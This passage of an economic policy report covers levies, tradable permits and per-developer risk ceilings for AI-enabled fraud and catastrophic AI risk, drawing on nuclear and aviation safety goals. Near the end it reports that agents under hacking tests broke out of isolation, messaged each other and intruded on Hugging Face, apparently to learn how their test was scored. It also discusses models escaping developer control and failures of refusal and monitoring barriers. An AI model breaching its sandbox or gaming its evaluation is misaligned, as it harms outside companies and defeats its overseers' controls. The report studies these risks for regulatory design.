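The government can reach the cheaper result without knowing anyone's costs by letting developers respond to a price. Suppose it issues 5 permits, each allowing one unit of fraud a year, and hands them out in proportion to past fraud. A and B get about 2.1 each and C gets 0.8. A would pay up to 5.8 for another permit, while B can cut a little more fraud at a marginal cost of 2.9, so they trade. The price settles at 4, and B sells about 1.1 permits, mostly to A. B still makes the largest cut, but selling permits lowers its net cost to about 3.7, from 4.3 without trading.

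A levy of 4 on each unit of fraud produces the same cuts, because each developer keeps cutting until the next reduction would cost more than the levy. The developers also pay 4 on each of the 5 units that remain, or 20 in all. That money goes to the government and is not a cost to the country as a whole, but it is a large bill for companies that spend only 14 on prevention. Auctioning the permits would raise the same amount.

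Baumol and Oates propose choosing a target, setting a charge and raising it until the target is met, so officials don't have to know in advance that the right levy is 4. This finds the cheapest cuts even if companies care more about growth than profit, as AI developers may, provided they minimize the cost of whatever they produce. Baumol and Oates warn that companies have to adapt each time the rate changes, so the government should tell them early that it may change. They would use such targets only where the existing harm is clearly large and feasible cuts would reduce it a lot. Fraud probably meets both conditions.

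Levies also have practical advantages. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes, and that the revenue could pay for AI oversight. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority under a special budget procedure, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen also list drawbacks, including measurement problems, lobbying and harm to innovation. They think taxation may not suit harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, at all.

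A permit market works poorly with very few traders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can train frontier models. In the example, B is the only seller, so it could demand more than 4 or refuse to sell to a rival. Levies and fixed shares don't depend on trading. With savings of only 1.5 a year, a government might reasonably prefer fixed shares to building a market for three companies.

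However, fixed shares work badly when harm is measured inaccurately. If A's limit is 3 units and it causes exactly 3, an estimate of 3.8 would put it in breach of the law. Under a levy of 4 per unit, the same error would cost it an extra 3.2.

Trading also assumes that one unit of fraud is as bad as another. Criminals might use A's model mainly to empty pension accounts and B's mainly for small card frauds. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated things are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between them reflects the expected harm. A government especially concerned about pension fraud could set a separate limit for it and not let developers trade it for card fraud.

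### When to fix the price and when to fix the quantity

If officials knew the developers' costs exactly, a levy of 4 and an issue of 5 permits would have the same effect. If they misjudge those costs, a levy still fixes the price of causing fraud, but the amount of fraud may differ from what they expected. With permits, the amount is fixed and the price may differ instead. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which of these errors is worse.

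Suppose every unit costs 2 more to prevent than officials expected. Under the levy, the developers stop cutting when their marginal cost reaches 4, after cuts of 1, 2 and 0.5 units. This leaves the national total at 12.5, well over the target of 9. With permits, the total is still 9, but the permit price rises to 6 and the cost of the cuts doubles to 28.

Whether the levy or permits are better depends on how harm grows with fraud. The levy saves 17.5 in costs but allows 3.5 more units of fraud. If each unit does 4 worth of harm, counting only the £100 million that victims lose, the extra harm is 14 and the levy is better by 3.5. But people might stop trusting online payments if fraud passed 10 units, and each unit beyond that might do 16 worth of harm. The extra harm would then be 44, and permits would be better by 26.5.

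Weitzman's general formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) ÷ 2(*C*″)²

σ² is the average squared error in officials' estimate of marginal cost. *C*″ is how fast marginal cost rises with each unit prevented, and *B*″, which is zero or negative, is how the benefit of preventing another unit changes. In the example, marginal cost rises from 0 to 4 over 7 units, so *C*″ is 4/7. If officials are typically wrong by 2, σ² is 4. With a constant benefit per unit, *B*″ is zero and Δ is 3.5, as above. If each unit prevented were worth 1 less than the one before, Δ would be about −2.6, and permits would be better. The formula is an approximation that works when errors are fairly small.

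Weitzman concludes that a price is better when benefits are close to constant, and a quantity limit is better when harm rises sharply at some point. His example is the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Uncertainty about harm doesn't affect the choice unless it is related to costs. For example, a new kind of scam might make fraud both more damaging and harder to prevent. This would favour permits, because under a levy developers would reduce fraud less just when reductions mattered most.

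He also finds that prices have a larger advantage over separate limits for each firm when there are many firms with independent costs, because a price shifts work to the firms that can do it most cheaply. AI developers use similar technology, so their costs may well rise together, in which case this advantage would be smaller.

For ordinary fraud, the formula probably favours a levy, because each additional £100 million of losses does about as much harm as the last. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, apply the same reasoning to greenhouse gases and find that a price gives several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Fraud often crosses borders, but Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, shows that under certain conditions each country can still apply the formula to its own costs and benefits.

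Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's case for quantity limits holds only if the levy has a single fixed rate. A levy could instead rise with harm. The country might charge 4 per unit until the three developers' combined total passed 6, and 16 per unit beyond that. If costs were 2 higher than expected, the developers would cut 6 units instead of 3.5, because the last cut would cost about 5.4, much less than the levy of 16. The national total would stay at 10.

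Each developer's rate would depend on what the others did, and none of them would know the total until the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell think taxes keep their advantage in practice despite this problem. The advantage is less certain for fraud, where the figures may arrive a year late. A flat levy that officials adjust once a year is easier to follow, but the country may miss its target for a year or two while they find the right rate.

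### Permits for computing power

All of these instruments require the government to measure harm by developer. Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests regulating computing power, or compute, instead. He is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, according to the World Economic Forum's *Joel Christoph*, and published the proposal in 2026. Cloud companies already record and bill the use of AI chips by the hour, so he argues that regulators can verify compute much as they measure emissions at a smokestack. The scheme would work like this:

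1. A regulator defines which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability.
2. It caps the total compute available for those runs in a given period.
3. Developers obtain permits for units of compute, with auctions as a source of public revenue.
4. Independent evaluations help to set a risk multiplier for each developer. Those with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse need fewer permits per unit of compute.
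5. Developers trade permits, so that scarce compute goes to its most valuable uses.
6. The regulator audits at random and raises penalties for repeated or serious breaches. It doesn't try to watch every run, only to make cheating cost more than complying.

The number of permits a developer needs is therefore

permits = compute × risk multiplier

If two developers each plan a run of 40 units of compute, the one with a multiplier of 0.75 needs 30 permits and the one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 60. At £1 million a permit, better safeguards would save £30 million, which is a strong incentive. But the multiplier also loosens the cap. The 90 permits that cover these two runs, a total of 80 units, would cover 120 units if both developers earned a multiplier of 0.75. The regulator would have to withdraw permits as safeguards improved or accept that total compute could grow.

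Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them, and would let groups of countries recognise each other's audits. He acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that permits would be only one layer alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also acknowledges that regulators might issue too many permits, as the EU did with carbon, and would have trouble defining high-stakes runs. Developers might split large runs to stay below the threshold, and governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research. He replies that banking regulators face similar problems when they set capital requirements by risk, and that imperfect pricing still works better than none.

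That reply is convincing only if the price applies to something closely related to the harm. Burning a ton of a given type of coal releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, but a unit of training compute has no fixed relationship to fraud. Two models might take the same compute to train while criminals use one ten times as much as the other. With equal multipliers, both developers would need the same number of permits. The multiplier could correct this only if evaluators could estimate how much fraud each model would cause, in which case the regulator could charge for the fraud directly.

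Compute is still a useful first filter. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies four features that make it attractive to regulators: they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies supply the chips. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute thresholds as one of the best available ways to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. But Koessler and colleagues argue that compute shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead, as it would if developers had to hold a compute-based permit before training.

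The link between training compute and risk is also weakening. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, as a good example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. A developer could comply with Christoph's cap on training and still release a model that helps with more fraud than its last one.

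Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, make a proposal that sounds similar but has a different purpose. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. Their permits cover inference, the computing that answers users' requests, and exclude training because they fear a cap there would hold back research. Each company would receive free allowances according to

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

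Output is the number of computations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs for each one. The regulator can use the assistance factor to favour clean energy or penalise past violations, for example. Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company uses less compute when it has to pay for permits as well as running costs. In the simplest version of their model, a permit price three times the running cost halves the company's compute use. But the proof takes the permit price as given, and allowances grow with output, so total use could still rise. The scheme also doesn't address fraud, because a model needs about as much computation to write a scam message as an honest one of the same length. A developer could serve criminals efficiently and sell its spare allowances. *Risk Tokens Economic Security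 in AI Safety* proposes classifying the use of models by risk, which addresses the harm more directly.

Compute permits make more sense when the aim is to slow AI development as a whole. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of AI chips and robots, auction tradable permits and pay the revenue to citizens. Governments in that scenario want to limit compute itself, rather than use it as a proxy for something else. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

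### When one fraud involves several models

For fraud, the government has to measure each developer's contribution, which can be difficult when criminals combine models. Suppose a criminal writes a message with developer A's model, clones a voice with developer B's and steals £12,000. One method is to assign each developer the losses that wouldn't have happened without its model. If the fraud needed both models, this method assigns the full £12,000 to each developer, counting it twice. If either model would have been enough on its own, it assigns nothing to either developer.

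The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids both results. It assigns each model the average amount that model adds to the loss across every order in which the models could have joined the fraud. A and B are each assigned £6,000 whether the fraud needed both models or only one.

Investigators will rarely know which tools a fraud depended on, so they might split each loss equally among the models they can identify. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of cases, but an equal split would consistently assign too much loss to a developer whose model criminals mostly use to correct their spelling. The best response is to average the results over several years, let developers submit evidence about how criminals use their models, and use the figures only to set shares or levies, not as proof that a developer was responsible for a particular crime.

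### Open-weight and foreign models

The publisher of an open-weight model can't see how people use the copies, so a yearly limit on fulfilled requests is of little use. The government could instead charge a single levy on release for the fraud it expects the model to cause. If experts expected 0.5 units of fraud a year for two years, the levy at a rate of 4 per unit would be 4. Critics could fairly say that such forecasts are unreliable and that the levy would discourage the release of models that researchers and small companies depend on. A sensible compromise is to charge only for the fraud a release adds beyond what criminals can already commit with existing open models, so the levy on many releases would be close to zero.

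The law can cover a foreign developer that sells to customers in the country, but it can't easily reach a service that criminals use abroad to defraud residents. The government can still reduce that fraud through banks and phone companies. In the example, the lowest cost of cutting *Q* units is 2*Q*²/7. If better payment checks prevented 1 of the 4 uncovered units, the developers would have to cut 6 units instead of 7, and their cost would fall from 14 to 10.3. The checks would be worth having if they cost less than the 3.7 saved, so the government should compare the two amounts before it tightens the developers' shares.

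### New entrants and free permits

A new developer has no past fraud on which to base a share. The government can hold back part of the 5 units for newcomers, but it may hold back too much or too little. If it gives everything to A, B and C, a newcomer has to buy permits from its competitors, who may not want to sell. Under a levy, newcomers pay the same rate as everyone else and don't need to buy permits from competitors. Their fraud still adds to the national total, so the rate may have to rise.

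Free permits based on past fraud also reward the developers that caused most of it. At a price of 4, the 5 permits in the example are worth 20, and A and B would receive five-sixths of that. A developer that had reduced fraud before the scheme began would get less. If developers knew which year would be the baseline, they would have a reason to delay safeguards until that year ended.

The government could divide the permits by number of users instead. If A had 100 million users and B and C had 50 million each, A would get 2.5 permits and the others 1.25 each. This would not reward past fraud, but developers might inflate their user numbers. The regulator would also have to reduce the permits per user as the market grew to keep the total at 5.

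An auction avoids these problems because newcomers and established developers pay the same price and nobody gains from a bad record. The usual objection is that companies will move abroad, which Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage" and give as their reason for free allocation. This objection is serious for a tax on electricity, since a company can run its computers elsewhere. It is weaker for fraud if the government charges for harm to its own residents, because a developer that moved its offices but kept serving the country would still have to pay. Some developers might leave the market altogether, and the country would lose useful products.

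### Fraud that moves to uncovered sources

Even if every developer stays and complies, criminals can switch to models outside the scheme. Let *d* be the share of prevented fraud that reappears there. The national total is then

total = 16 − *Q*(1 − *d*)

If the developers cut 7 units and a fifth of that fraud moves elsewhere, the total is 10.4. The country misses its target even though all three developers have met their limits, because the displaced fraud exceeds the margin of safety. To restore the margin, the developers would have to cut 8.75 units at a cost of about 21.9, more than 50% above the original 14. B would have to eliminate its contribution.

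Tighter limits would not be enough if more than half of the harm they prevented moved elsewhere, because the total would stay above 10 units even if the three developers prevented all 12 that they cause. A critic could conclude that the scheme would burden legal companies and send their worst customers to other providers.

Not every criminal will switch to an uncovered model, because those models may be less capable or harder to use, and some scams won't be worth the extra effort. Nobody knows in advance how large *d* would be, but investigators can estimate it by recording which models appear in fraud cases before and after the limits take effect. If total fraud falls much less than the covered developers' share of it does, the government should stop tightening their limits and spend the money on payment checks and policing, which work against fraud from any model.

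## Setting a limit for each developer when one failure could be catastrophic

If one developer's mistake could cause a catastrophe, a government has to limit the probability of such a mistake in advance, at every developer, because annual figures would come too late. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long worked this way. They start with a risk that society will accept and derive from it figures that engineers can apply to one reactor or one aircraft system.

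### Nuclear power: from the neighbours to the reactor core

Engineers had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a study in 1975. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the agency to explain how safe it wanted plants to be. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency began trying out a set of safety goals in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986.

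The 1986 policy holds that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the NRC quantified "significant" with two goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. The agency considered these fractions low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry.

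An engineer can't design a cooling pump around a goal for the neighbours, so NRC staff worked back to the reactor itself. In simplified form, a neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death is

*r* = *d* × *f* × *k*

Here *d* is the yearly chance of severe damage to the reactor core, *f* is the chance that the containment building then fails early, and *k* is the chance that the resulting release kills a given neighbour. Benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 for *d* and 1 in 10 for *f* give a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a large early release. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses the goal for *r* as 5 in 10 million, so a plant at both benchmarks meets it if *k* is at most 1 in 20.

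The NRC's advisers wanted separate figures for the core and the containment because, in 1980, they doubted that anyone could show convincingly that meltdowns were much rarer than 1 in 10,000, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and several faults at once. They preferred to ask for a level that operators could demonstrate and then require a second barrier. They also wanted to avoid a plant with an excellent core and a poor containment building.

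Deriving a specific limit from a broader goal can go wrong. The 1986 policy suggested that large releases of radiation should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". After years of work on a definition, NRC staff concluded in 1993 that any version would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the Commission let them stop.

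None of these numbers is a condition of an operator's licence. The Commission decided in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain for that. Operators must obey the ordinary safety regulations, and officials use the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for nuclear plants as a class. The estimates do affect some decisions about individual plants. If an operator wants to change a plant whose estimated chance of core damage is above 1 in 10,000 a year, NRC staff expect the change to lower that figure or leave it unchanged.

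The goals also do not limit the total risk across a country. If a country has 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the chance of core damage in at least one of them is about 1 per cent a year. A goal meant to protect a plant's neighbours can tolerate this, because few people live near more than one plant. But everyone in a country may be exposed to the risk from every frontier developer, so a government would have to set a limit on the total risk from AI and divide it among developers.

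### Aviation: from the accident record to one in a billion

Aviation regulators did divide a total. In the 1960s British officials needed a safety standard for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents were happening about once in a million flight-hours.
2. Roughly 10 per cent of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems, so such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight-hours.
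3. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically.
4. They gave each of these an equal share, which came to one in a billion flight-hours.

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA describes the number as a tool for analysing designs, not a goal for the accident rate.

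The FAA does not let manufacturers rely on calculated probabilities alone. Designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They can use probabilities for combinations of failures, but they must check that the failures are independent. A burst pipe, for instance, might damage two systems that sit close together. A calculation that puts a failure at one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

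International aviation rules have also tried to connect a national target with duties on companies. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, defined an "acceptable level of safety performance" as the level that a state's authorities agree to achieve across its civil aviation system, and required them to express it as targets and indicators. Airlines and other service providers run their own safety management systems alongside the state's programme, and ICAO treats the two as complementary parts of one strategy.

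ICAO's requirement that states set an acceptable level of safety performance closely parallels a national outcome standard, but states found it hard to apply. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) cites these difficulties and replaces the requirement with more basic ones for managing safety performance. The change applies from 26 November 2026 (ICAO, *Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2026), and companies will keep their own safety systems. Aviation authorities struggled to set a national level even with decades of accident records, so AI regulators should expect to revise their first attempt.

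### Dividing a ceiling of 1 in 1,000

There is no record of AI catastrophes to start from, so a government would have to choose its ceiling politically, as the NRC chose 0.1 per cent. Take a hypothetical ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year for the chance that any frontier developer causes a catastrophe. When probabilities are this small, they almost add up, so each developer's share is roughly

*p* = *P* ÷ *n*

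where *P* is the national ceiling and *n* is the number of developers. Five developers would get 1 in 5,000 each, and ten would get 1 in 10,000 each.

Those figures leave no room for error or for risk from sources the law doesn't cover, such as foreign developers and copies of open-weight models. A cautious government might set aside 0.2 in 1,000 as a safety margin and 0.3 in 1,000 for those sources. Dividing the remaining 0.5 in 1,000 equally among five developers would give each a limit of 1 in 10,000.

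Equal shares make more sense here than they did for fraud. A developer with few customers can still train a dangerous model, so its share should not depend on its sales. If people who want to misuse a model look for the weakest safeguards, a generous limit for one company would also undermine the strict limits on the others.

A developer cannot test whether its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000, just as a nuclear operator cannot observe the risk to its neighbours. Officials would have to divide that limit among the possible routes to catastrophe. They could start by assuming ten routes, such as theft of a model's weights, help with a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control, and limit each to 1 in 50,000 a year. The NRC's advisers similarly supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about a tenth of a safety objective.

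The developer would need at least two barriers for each route. For biological misuse, the first might be the model's refusals and the second monitoring that detects dangerous requests and blocks the account. If a dangerous user gets past the refusals once in 500 years and the monitoring misses 1 such case in 100, the combined risk is 1 in 50,000 per year.

This calculation works only if the barriers fail independently. If one in ten of the successful attacks on the refusals also defeats the monitoring, perhaps because both rely on the same underlying model, the combined risk is about 1 in 4,600. This one route would then exceed the developer's whole share of 1 in 5,000.

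The aviation rule about single failures may therefore be more useful for AI than the billion-to-one figure. An auditor could switch off a model's refusals in a test and see whether the monitoring still catches attempts at misuse. The law could require every developer to pass such tests, and officials could use the figure of 1 in 5,000 mainly to judge whether the tests are strict enough. A company whose estimated risk was 1 in 4,000 would not automatically have broken the law, because the estimate could easily be wrong by more than the gap between those two figures.

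Although nobody can breach the limit itself, a company that failed the tests would be in breach, and a court could judge whether it had failed them. The NRC's goals have the same indirect role.

When a manufacturer has no good data on a new system, the FAA also lets it build in extra caution, collect data once the aircraft is in service, and use the results to relax some requirements, such as how often airlines must inspect the system. AI developers could earn looser requirements in the same way, but they replace their models so quickly that the extra caution would often have to stay in place for a model's whole life.

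### Shared mistakes, several models and new developers

Developers can share mistakes as well as technology. If all five used the same method to estimate their risk and it gave answers ten times too low, each would report 1 in 5,000 when its true risk was 1 in 500. The national risk would be about 1 per cent, ten times the ceiling, and comparing the companies' reports would not reveal the error. A regulator should therefore have outside assessors make some of the estimates using different methods.

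The limit has to apply to each developer as a whole, not to each model. If five developers each ran four models and every model had a limit of 1 in 5,000, the national total could reach 1 in 250. If the same limit applied to the developer, a company with four equally risky models would have to keep each one below 1 in 20,000. Older versions would count for as long as people could use them. Regulators would also have to treat companies under common ownership as one developer, or a company could double its allowance by opening a subsidiary.

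A sixth developer with the same limit as the original five would raise the total allowed risk to about 1 in 830. The government could cut each developer's limit to 1 in 6,000, but existing developers would then have to strengthen their safeguards each time a competitor arrived. It could instead make the newcomer buy a share from its rivals, who might refuse to sell. A simpler solution is to set each limit from the start as if there were already ten developers. With only five in the market, the total would be 1 in 2,000, and the unused half would be an extra safety margin until others arrived.

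### Whether developers could trade their limits

Because small probabilities add up, developers could in principle trade risk allowances as companies trade allowances for sulphur dioxide emissions. Suppose five developers are each allowed a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Developer A could halve its risk for £20 million, while developer B would exceed its allowance by 1 in 10,000 unless it spent £100 million. If A sold half its allowance to B for £60 million, A's limit would fall to 1 in 10,000 and B's would rise to 3 in 10,000. The total would still be 1 in 1,000, and each company would be £40 million better off than without the trade.

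For misuse, total risk might not stay the same. People who failed to get help from A's safer model could turn to B's, so B's risk would rise by more than the trade allowed. The simple sum is more plausible for accidents inside a company, where nobody is choosing between developers.

Measurement is a harder problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, describes two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. According to the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at one of them, Watts Bar, than at the other. After some recalculation, the difference was only twofold. If A's estimate of 1 in 10,000 were too low by the same factor, about 6.5, its real risk would be 6.5 in 10,000, more than three times what it was allowed before it sold anything.

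A market could make these errors worse. Developers with over-optimistic assessors would appear to have the most allowance to spare, so they would sell the most. Buyers would have no reason to object, since an allowance would be valid even if the seller's estimate was wrong. Sulphur dioxide trading avoided this problem because instruments in each chimney measured the emissions.

In pollution markets, regulators can also correct mistakes afterwards by fining a plant or cutting its later allowances. After an AI catastrophe, no later cut could make up for the harm, and the developer might be unable to pay even a small part of the cost. The EU discovered its surplus of carbon allowances as soon as the first verified emissions figures came out. Regulators would have no such figures for catastrophic risk, and several years without a catastrophe would not show that the limits were working.

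On current evidence, governments should not let developers trade allowances for catastrophic risk with each other. The case is stronger for letting a developer move its allowance between its own models, as a carmaker does under a fleet average, because the same assessors can examine all the models involved and the company remains responsible for the total. Each model would still need to meet a minimum standard.

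### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, rather than their total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list possible baselines, including human performance, the technology available in an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They consider the general approach sensible, partly because a difference in risk is easier to measure than the total.

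How much risk a new model appears to add can depend heavily on the baseline. In a hypothetical test, volunteers try to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Of those using only internet search, 10 per cent succeed, compared with 18 per cent using the best AI model already on the market and 19 per cent using a new model. The new model raises the success rate by 9 percentage points compared with a world without modern AI, but by only 1 point compared with today's market.

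*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that under a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable.

If a rule allowed any release that added no more than 1 in 10,000 to the existing yearly risk, five developers that each released three models in a year could together add up to 15 in 10,000. Every release would comply, but that total would exceed the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. A developer could also split one large advance into several small updates, each within the limit.

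### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned lowering its safeguards only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Under its broader policy of May 2025, Anthropic might lower them if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be "small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

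OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained a similar clause with more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

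The other companies' clauses were less direct:

- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said it might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model.
- Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models.
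- Amazon compared its own with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

To use such a clause fairly, a company must first establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. They note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a threshold. Rivals reveal less about their safeguards than about their models' abilities.

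Even with perfect information, total risk could rise. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both. An attacker might know only the famous model, or prefer it to an open-weight model that is harder to run. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. If one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second one could double the risk.

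Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then fall. One careless company could cause several others to weaken their safeguards at once, or each company could make small reductions that nobody adds up. They find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to lower its safety standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

### The case for marginal risk

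Developers can reasonably object that if a dangerous model is already freely available, a company that spends months preventing its own model from giving the same help may protect nobody. Its customers face delays and refused requests, and some may move to the careless rival. For misuse, the weakest-link rule supports this argument, because strengthening the best safeguards doesn't reduce the risk while attackers can use the least protected model.

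Some industries also routinely compare new technology with existing technology. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, which prevents standards from falling. A clause that lets a company move towards its weakest competitor also relies on comparison, but it allows standards to fall.

Someone can also be legally liable for harm that would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that better protection there would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

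Marginal risk is useful for estimating the effect of one company's decision, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much risk a country should accept. Under a national ceiling of 1 in 1,000, a careless competitor leaves *less* of the allowed risk for everyone else. If an open-weight model carried a risk of 0.6 in 1,000, only 0.4 in 1,000 would remain for five developers, or 1 in 12,500 each. If the model carried 1 in 1,000 by itself, no limits on the other developers could bring the country below the ceiling. The government would have to deal with the model directly or reduce the harm in other ways, such as controlling access to laboratory materials.

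A regulator could still use marginal risk without letting the national total gradually rise. It would measure that total against a fixed pre-AI baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, and require every developer to report its models' risk against the same baseline. Developers could also report a comparison with current models. If independent tests showed that a particular safeguard no longer prevented any harm, the regulator would first try to bring the careless developer up to the common standard, and could then relax the safeguard for everyone. A company could not decide on its own to relax its safeguards.

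### Covering training and internal use

A limit that applied only after a developer released a model would miss some of the most serious failures, because agents can harm other companies during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages. The agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

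The intrusion shows that the risk starts before release, so a developer's share has to cover training, testing, its own staff's use of models, and theft of an unreleased model's weights. The tests that regulators require to prove a model safe would also count toward that share, because they can involve giving the model dangerous tools. The intrusion was not a catastrophe, and one case isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI's yearly risk is above or below 1 in 5,000.

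The single-failure rule is more useful at this stage than comparisons with competitors, which are little help because other companies' weak safeguards don't affect whether a developer's own agents can break out of a test. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from outside systems. Under the rule, they would have to assume that the sandbox fails and show that something else, such as live monitoring that can shut the test down, would stop the agents in time.

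Day-to-day conduct matters as much as design. In 1987 the NRC's advisers wanted a separate safety objective for plant operation, because risk calculations dealt mainly with design. The Commission agreed that operation was vital but added no such objective, noting that nobody could quantify it in the same way. Similarly, a technician at an AI developer could mistakenly connect a well-designed sandbox to the internet.

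Applying every precaution to every experiment would slow research for little benefit. The strictest duties could begin when a model reaches a set level of hacking or biological skill, or when a developer gives it access to outside systems. The regulator would then need to know about powerful models while developers were still training them.

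## What laws and bills now require of developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the closest attempt at a national limit on the risk from frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill defines how much catastrophic risk is acceptable in a model and would have government-licensed private bodies judge whether the largest developers meet that standard. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Existing laws in American states and the EU mostly require developers to write safety plans and follow them.

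### An acceptable level of risk for each model

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

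The words "single incident" exclude nearly all diffuse harm. Even if the AI-related losses that Americans report to the FBI rose a hundredfold, they would not count as a catastrophe under the bill unless one incident caused more than $1 billion in losses.

A developer's safeguards are acceptable under the bill if a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is

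*B* > *p* × *H*

Here *B* is the model's expected yearly benefit, *p* is the yearly chance that it causes a catastrophe, and *H* is the cost of that catastrophe.

This test allows more risk from more useful models. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a model that brings $50 billion a year in benefits could pass with a yearly chance of catastrophe just under 5 per cent, a risk few people would accept from a power station. The bill also does not define "benefits", so a developer might count everything its customers gain from the model, while a sceptic would count only the improvement over models those customers already have.

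### How every model could pass while national risk rises

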